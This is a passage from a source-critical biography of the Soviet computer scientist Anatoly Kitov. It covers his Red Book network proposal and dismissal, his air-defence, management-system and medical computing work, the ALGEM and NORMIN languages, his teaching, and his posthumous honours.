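Kitov wrote to Khrushchev on 7 January 1959, three weeks before a party congress that was to adopt a seven-year plan. The historians Kuteinikov and Shilov print the whole letter in the 2021 collection, from a copy that Kitov signed and dated. He praised Khrushchev's reforms, which had moved the management of industry from ministries to regional councils, then listed what was still wrong with planning, accounting and supply. He wrote that cuts in administrative staff were largely fictitious, because officials abolished vacant jobs or found similar work elsewhere for the people they dismissed. He wanted computers to take over much of the administrative work, first in the largest enterprises and ministries. He expected resistance, and asked for a state body with the power to inspect any office and reorganise it.

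Leonid Brezhnev, then a Central Committee secretary, handled the letter and called Kitov in. Kitov later told a colleague that Brezhnev said the party preferred to discuss problems with leading workers and collective farmers. Kitov asked whether Brezhnev would also consult them if he fell ill.

The letter had some effect, according to the museum. A commission considered it and drafted a party and government decree on speeding up the production and use of computers. Isaev remembered that Berg chaired the commission and that it approved of Kitov's initiative. Kuteinikov and Shilov suggest that the letter also prompted a Central Committee resolution of June 1959 on electronics in industry. This is possible, but they acknowledge that no historian has yet studied the commission's papers, and the congress had endorsed computers for controlling production processes before the commission met. The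 leadership did not take up Kitov's main proposal, to manage the whole economy by computer.

### The Red Book

He tried again that autumn, with a second letter and a project of about 200 pages that became known as the Red Book. Kitov proposed to join the country's computers into one network of computing centres, to give the state better control of its economy and armed forces. In peacetime the network would serve both the economy and the army, and in an emergency it would switch entirely to defence. Military staff would run the centres, because he trusted their discipline and computers were still too scarce to spread among offices that might leave them idle. Admirers have called the network a forerunner of the internet, though its purpose was different.

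The 2021 editors say that the Red Book is still classified, so everything written about it rests on memories and summaries. Even its title is uncertain. The museum's version refers to a project for overcoming the lag in computers, while the version Mironov calls precise refers to ways of automating management in the armed forces and the economy. Nobody outside the archives can check how the centres were to exchange data, what the network would have cost or how harsh the criticism was. Igor Poletaev's son has written that his father co-wrote the document. The editors reject this, citing colleagues' memoirs and the fact that only Kitov was punished, but he could have been punished alone for signing and sending a document that others helped write.

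By all accounts, Kitov's report opened with an attack on the Defense Ministry for being slow to develop and introduce computers. The Central Committee passed the report to the ministry for review.

Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky chaired the commission. He had visited the centre some time before and asked detailed questions about the machines. Kitov spoke to about two dozen people, most of them military men. In his 1996 interview he recalled them protesting that the army would not carry out any economic tasks. Krinitsky, Lyapunov, Poletaev and other scientists supported the project, but the commission rejected it. Kitov lost his party membership and his post in mid-1960. The museum dates both events to July, while the 2021 editors say he was at the centre until June. The army's political directorate then barred him from command positions.

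### Why he was dismissed

The commission said it rejected the project because military and civilian work should be kept separate. This objection had some merit, since generals and planners sharing a network would each have had a claim on the other's machines, and the army would have been responsible for the economy's calculations. But it doesn't explain why Kitov was expelled from the party.

Kitov suspected that many officials feared for their jobs. Konstantin Kurbakov, a computer scientist and friend, supports him in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Memories of Joint Work with Anatoly Ivanovich Kitov*, where he recalls officials asking why these people should make decisions for them and what would happen to the party's leading role under the project. However, Kurbakov was describing a meeting at the State Committee on Science and Technology, and Kuteinikov and Shilov date such discussions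 to the early 1960s. His memories are good evidence of why the idea of a national network kept meeting resistance, but weaker evidence of what Rokossovsky's officers were thinking.

The ministry's offence at Kitov's criticism best explains his punishment. He had told the head of the party that his own ministry was failing, and the ministry then judged him. He also had few friends among the people who handled party discipline. Mironov says that Kitov could be rude to the centre's political officers when they interfered in scientific work, and that they later took the opportunity to retaliate. Fear of losing power may well have added to the ministry's anger, but Kitov might have lost only his project if the Red Book had been less insulting.

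Peters calls the proceedings a "show trial". Kitov did have little chance before a commission of the ministry he had criticised, but the term is otherwise misleading. Show trials are meant for an audience, and this was a closed hearing on a secret document. The known penalties were expulsion, dismissal and the bar on command, and none of the accounts mentions a criminal charge.

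## What did Kitov do after his dismissal, and how was he honoured?

### Air-defence software

Kitov kept working for the military after he was banned from command positions. In 1960 the army sent him to NII-5, an institute where he had once spoken on cybernetics, and a former postgraduate recalled that he ran its programming department in 1962. The party readmitted him in 1961. A district committee cancelled the charges against him, which had included slandering the armed forces, careerism and reacting wrongly to criticism. In his 1996 interview, Kitov said the party commission had hinted all along that the expulsion was temporary.

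His department wrote programs for the computers that controlled air defences. Konstantin Kolin, another of his postgraduates, says in Shilov and Kitov's collection that the staff did not even know what other Soviet institutes were doing, and that programs went into service straight after tests on the firing range. The American AN/FSQ-7 was already in service, so Kolin and the Russian Virtual Computer Museum are wrong to call this the first work of its kind in the world, but NII-5 probably had to find its own methods because of the secrecy.

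In 1963 Kitov defended a doctorate, a degree above the candidate's degree he already held, at a closed session of what is now the Institute of Control Sciences. The vote was unanimous. His dissertation described the M-100 and the use of computers in air defence, including how to remove noise from radar signals, predict an aircraft's path and calculate where a missile should intercept it.

The last of these is a more elaborate version of his wartime fuse problem. In the simplest case, an aircraft 60 kilometres away flies straight at the launcher at 300 metres a second, and the missile flies at 900. They meet after *t* seconds, when

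60,000 − 300*t* = 900*t*

which gives *t* = 50 and a meeting point 45 kilometres from the launcher. But the program has to work out the aircraft's speed from radar readings. If it uses two readings taken ten seconds apart, and each may be wrong by 200 metres, the speed may be wrong by 40 metres a second. Over 50 seconds that puts the aircraft two kilometres from where the program expects it, so the noise has to come out first.

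Kitov left military service in June 1967. Tuchkov gives the date as 26 June, but the list of documents in the same volume dates the defence minister's order 28 June, and the order is the better guide. In it, the minister thanked Kitov for his "long and irreproachable service". The museum puts his departure in the mid-1960s, probably referring to his transfer to the Ministry of Radio Industry, where he worked for a time while still a colonel.

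### A management system for the arms industry

Kitov was chief designer of the ministry's automated management system, probably from 1965 to 1972, the dates given by his friend Nikolai Medvedev. Shilov's reference entry gives 1963 as the start, but the government did not set up the ministry until 1965. Kitov also ran the ministry's main computing centre and was deputy director of one of its research institutes.

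The system collected figures from the ministry's factories, institutes and departments and used them for planning, accounting and supply. Officials could see what materials they had, how far each research project had got and how military and civilian orders were progressing. Tuchkov credits it with steadier production and fewer clerical errors but gives no figures. He also calls it a local version of the network in the Red Book. That comparison is fair, although adopting this system only required a minister to let computers into his own ministry.

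A state commission certified the system as the model for nine defence-industry ministries, and Kitov headed the council of their chief designers. The project's scientific head was Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv and the best-known Soviet advocate of computerised management. He and Kitov were close friends, and Kitov's son Vladimir later married Glushkov's daughter Olga.

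The figure of nine ministries may be unreliable. Tuchkov's list includes the chemical and electrical-equipment ministries, while the usual list of nine has the ministries for ammunition and communications equipment instead. The communications equipment ministry dates only from 1974. Several ministries certainly could have copied the system, but it is unclear how many ran a working version.

Kitov kept pushing for the national network. In 1964 he joined a group under Glushkov that proposed about 100 large computing centres, linked to some 20,000 smaller ones in enterprises and other organisations. The Central Statistical Administration objected, and the draft then passed between it and the state planning committee, Gosplan, for years without approval. Kitov was in charge of one of the larger projects himself when he wrote, in a report that the Central Committee commissioned in 1967, that more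 than ten years of work had produced little except talk, promises and showpiece projects.

### ALGEM

Management work also needed a different programming language. ALGOL-60, published in 1960, was an international language designed mainly for numerical calculation. A program could contain fixed text, such as a heading to print, but could not store text in a variable and change it. Factory records consist largely of names, addresses and descriptions, which programmers first had to convert into numbers.

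Kitov's language, ALGEM, extended ALGOL-60 with text variables and compound variables that combined text and numbers. Programs could compare pieces of text, join them or cut characters out of them, and could handle large files of records with the same layout. A translator turned ALGEM programs into instructions for the Minsk computers, which Soviet industry built in large numbers.

The following invented stock file shows what this made possible:

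| Record | Part | Factory | Quantity | Next record for this factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | transformer | Ryazan | 340 | 4 |
| 2 | relay | Penza | 1,200 | 3 |
| 3 | transformer | Penza | 90 | none |
| 4 | relay | Ryazan | 500 | none |

In ALGEM a programmer could represent each row as a single compound item, while ALGOL-60 would have required a separate numerical array for each column and a code number for every part and factory.

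The last column illustrates what Kitov called associative programming. To add up the stock at Ryazan, the program starts at record 1, finds the number 4 and goes straight to record 4. In a file of 10,000 records with 40 from Ryazan, it reads 40 records instead of 10,000. But the links take up memory, and the program has to update them whenever someone adds or removes a record.

Kitov acknowledged that foreign programmers knew these methods under other names, such as list processing. He had followed their work since NII-5, where he gave a postgraduate a foreign article on lists to translate and told him that lists were the future of programming. The student later credited him with foreseeing languages like Lisp before the name existed, but the American computer scientist John McCarthy had published Lisp in 1960. Kitov instead deserves credit for keeping up with foreign journals, which few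 people at a secret institute did.

Tuchkov calls ALGEM a serious breakthrough and says that hundreds of management systems in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe used it. COBOL, an American business language, had offered text and grouped records since 1960, so ALGEM was a breakthrough at most for Soviet computing. ALGEM was certainly more than a paper design. Kitov's students published a book on the ALGEM programming system in 1970, and he published his own 400-page book on programming for economics and management in 1971.

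### Medical computing

At the start of the 1970s, Kitov moved into health care. He spent two years as deputy director of a medical information institute, then headed the department for automated management systems in the Health Ministry's Third Main Directorate, which looked after workers in the nuclear industry.

His health-care system organised the ministry's information by medical speciality, region and time. An official could follow, say, the number of surgical beds in one region from year to year and use the figures for planning. But much medical information had no standard form, so two doctors could describe the same illness in different words, and a computer would treat the descriptions as two illnesses.

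NORMIN was Kitov's answer to this. Tuchkov calls it a programming language, but the museum describes it as a query language, and Yulia Romanova, who wrote her dissertation on it, as a system based on "normalised" natural language. Users wrote in ordinary words but with a limited vocabulary and grammar. Suppose that someone wants to know whether any chemist in a certain part of Moscow still has insulin. In a language of this kind the question might become:

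*Find pharmacies in Krasnopresnensky district with insulin in stock.*

The computer looks up each word in a dictionary, replaces synonyms with a standard term and works out from the grammar what each word refers to. It then searches for records in which the district is Krasnopresnensky, the medicine is insulin and the quantity is above zero. The restrictions exclude phrases such as "old patients' records", in which either the patients or the records may be old.

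Tuchkov says that people used NORMIN to find medicines in Moscow's warehouses and pharmacies, and the museum says it was widely used. But Pavel Muzychkin, who worked with Kitov from 1980, remembers successive postgraduates developing the system out of enthusiasm, without funding, and an attempt to introduce it in one institute's patent department. Romanova had to keep finding new organisations to try out her part of the work. NORMIN may have done better in medicine in the 1970s, but a widely used system would normally have had funding.

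Kitov also wrote three books on the subject: one on automation in health care (1976), *Introduction to Medical Cybernetics* (1977) and *Medical Cybernetics* (1983).

The first hospital to use one of his systems was Moscow's Hospital No. 6, which belonged to the Third Main Directorate. Kitov told his interviewer that he bought its computer, an American PDP-11/70, in 1975. The museum says he used all his influence to get it while doctors there were treating people from the Chernobyl disaster, but the reactor exploded in April 1986, and he had left the Health Ministry in 1980. The museum also describes the computer as one of the fastest of the mid-1970s. Tuchkov correctly places the management system before the Chernobyl patients. The hospital may still have been using the computer in 1986.

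The purchase was difficult even apart from Chernobyl. Kitov said that the United States Congress had to approve the sale, though export licences normally came from the Commerce Department. The manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation, had to be allowed to inspect the machine at any hour to check that nobody was using it for military work. This was a reasonable worry, since the buyer was the medical service of the nuclear industry.

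### Work abroad

Kitov had visited the same company in the United States and written down the prices of its computers. He travelled surprisingly freely for a man with his history. He attended a conference in Vienna in 1957, posing as an employee of a civilian science committee, and went to France in 1964 and the United States in 1966, 1967 and 1971. On his American trips he visited IBM and lectured at the University of Michigan and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He also edited Russian translations of Western books, including Gerard Salton's work on information retrieval and a book on IBM's Stretch computer.

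In the 1970s he represented the Soviet Union on the medical committee of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), an association of national computing societies. He took part in MedInfo, the congress the committee held every three years, in Stockholm in 1974, Toronto in 1977 and Tokyo in 1980. He chaired the biomedical research section in Toronto and helped select the papers for Tokyo. Shilov's entry dates his work as representative to 1975–1982. Tuchkov's figure of twelve years is harder to accept, because he connects it with Kitov's time at the Health Ministry, which lasted about ten.

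### The Plekhanov Institute

Kitov retired from the ministry in 1980, at sixty, and soon became head of the computing department at the Plekhanov Institute of the National Economy in Moscow. Tuchkov says that the institute created the department for him after he refused to take over the one led by his friend Kurbakov. But Muzychkin, who was already on the staff, remembers Kitov replacing Anatoly Korchagin as head of an existing department. Kitov led the department for about ten years and stayed on as a professor until 1997.

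Most of the institute's students had no access to its large computers and worked with slide rules and mechanical calculators. Kitov wanted them to have small computers and chose the Iskra-226, a Soviet copy of the American Wang 2200 that used the simple language BASIC and stored programs on floppy disks. The state reserved these machines for Gosplan and other central bodies, but Kitov knew the head of Gosplan's computing department and got some for a teaching laboratory.

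Nearly all the lecturers learned to program, and students could finally run programs themselves. Muzychkin says this made the switch to personal computers at the end of the 1980s almost painless. He adds that Kitov learned to use the Iskra but, for some reason, showed no desire to work on it.

Kitov opposed the use of teaching machines, telling colleagues that a computer "has no pedagogical force". He also thought it premature to introduce computing lessons in schools that had no computers.

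Kitov was persistent with his postgraduates. Romanova finished her dissertation on time, but the council due to examine it did not meet for about two years. By then she had a baby and a job, and she told Kitov she was giving up. He said he understood, but that she would be his first postgraduate not to defend a dissertation. She found another council and defended within six months. According to the museum, he supervised forty dissertations. His students came from as far away as Cameroon and North Korea, and one worked on a computer code for Korean writing.

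### The last appeals

On 9 October 1985, seven months after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, Kitov sent him a letter about thirty years of computer use in the Soviet economy. He wrote that the leadership was making its third attempt to automate management and would fail again unless it changed its approach. The country had no reliable personal computers, and nobody had planned how to reorganise management around them. He proposed a state committee, directly under the Politburo, with authority over every ministry and enterprise in these matters.

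Yu. N. Samokhin, an official from the Central Committee's economic department, telephoned soon afterwards, and Kitov wrote down what he said. Samokhin thanked him but explained that the Politburo had functions other than automating the economy and had already adopted a computing programme in January. When Kitov asked for a written answer, he learned that the department did not give them.

In 1986 the government did create a state committee for computing, though under the Council of Ministers and without the powers he wanted.

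Kitov then submitted "Thirty Years of Cybernetics in the USSR" and "The Problem of Radically Improving the Management of the National Economy" to the party's theoretical journal, *Kommunist*, but the editors declined both. Shilov and Kitov date the first article to 1987–88 and the second to 1989. Their collection contains letters from the journal to Kitov dated 13 February 1987 and 6 February 1990. If the earlier letter was the refusal of the first article, he must have written at least a version of it by early 1987.

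By then the leadership was giving enterprises more independence, and a system designed to manage them from Moscow was losing its purpose. Kitov did not change his mind, and told *Komputerra* in 1996 that a pure market economy would lead to nothing good and that the state needed automated planning. He also argued that computers had kept developed countries free of crises for thirty or forty years, but those countries had recessions in the mid-1970s and early 1980s.

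Ruslan Khasbulatov, an economist at the institute who later chaired Russia's parliament, goes further and says that Kitov's ideas could have saved the Soviet Union. He appeals to Wagner's law, which he takes to mean that the state's role grows as economic life becomes more complex. Even if that is true, it does not follow that a computerised plan would have worked. Like the existing central plans, it would have relied on figures from factory managers, who had good reason to understate what they could produce and ask for more materials than they needed.

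### Honours

Kitov's best-attested distinctions during his lifetime were academic: the artillery academy's gold medal, his doctorate and his professorship. He also held elected office in international medical computing. The Academy of Sciences never elected him. Tuchkov says Kitov thought campaigning for a place was beneath him and had no idea how to do it. Georgy Meshcheryakov, who worked with him at Computing Center No. 1 and again at the Plekhanov Institute, thought he deserved far more titles and awards than he had.

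He was seriously ill in his last years and died in Moscow on 14 October 2005. Colleagues who visited him that May found he still remembered everyone in the department by first name and patronymic.

Most of the recognition came after his death, much of it from people who had known him. Friends and colleagues held a memorial evening at the House of Scientists in November 2005. A short biography called *Icebreaker* and a longer one by V. A. Dolgov followed in 2009. In *Anatoly Kitov*, presented at an IFIP conference in Brisbane, Kitov and Shilov (2010) said that his work had been hushed up for political reasons. That may be true of the Red Book, and secrecy covered his military computers, but the state also published his textbook for universities and sent him to congresses on three continents.

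The Plekhanov Institute, by then a university, named a lecture room after Kitov in 2013, published Tuchkov's biography of him as a separate book in 2014 and holds an annual conference in his name. Russian state television's culture channel showed a documentary, *The Internet of Colonel Kitov*, whose title repeats the usual comparison with the internet. Shilov and Vladimir Kitov published the first edition of their collection for his centenary in 2020. A shorter book in English also appeared that year (Kitov, Muzychkin and Nedelkin (2020), in *From Cybernetics and Automated Management Systems to Digital Economics*), and the same three writers published *Born to be first* in 2025 for the 105th anniversary of his birth.

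The Defense Ministry's journal, *Voennaya Mysl* (Military Thought), also marked the centenary with an article calling Kitov the founder of military cybernetics in the USSR.
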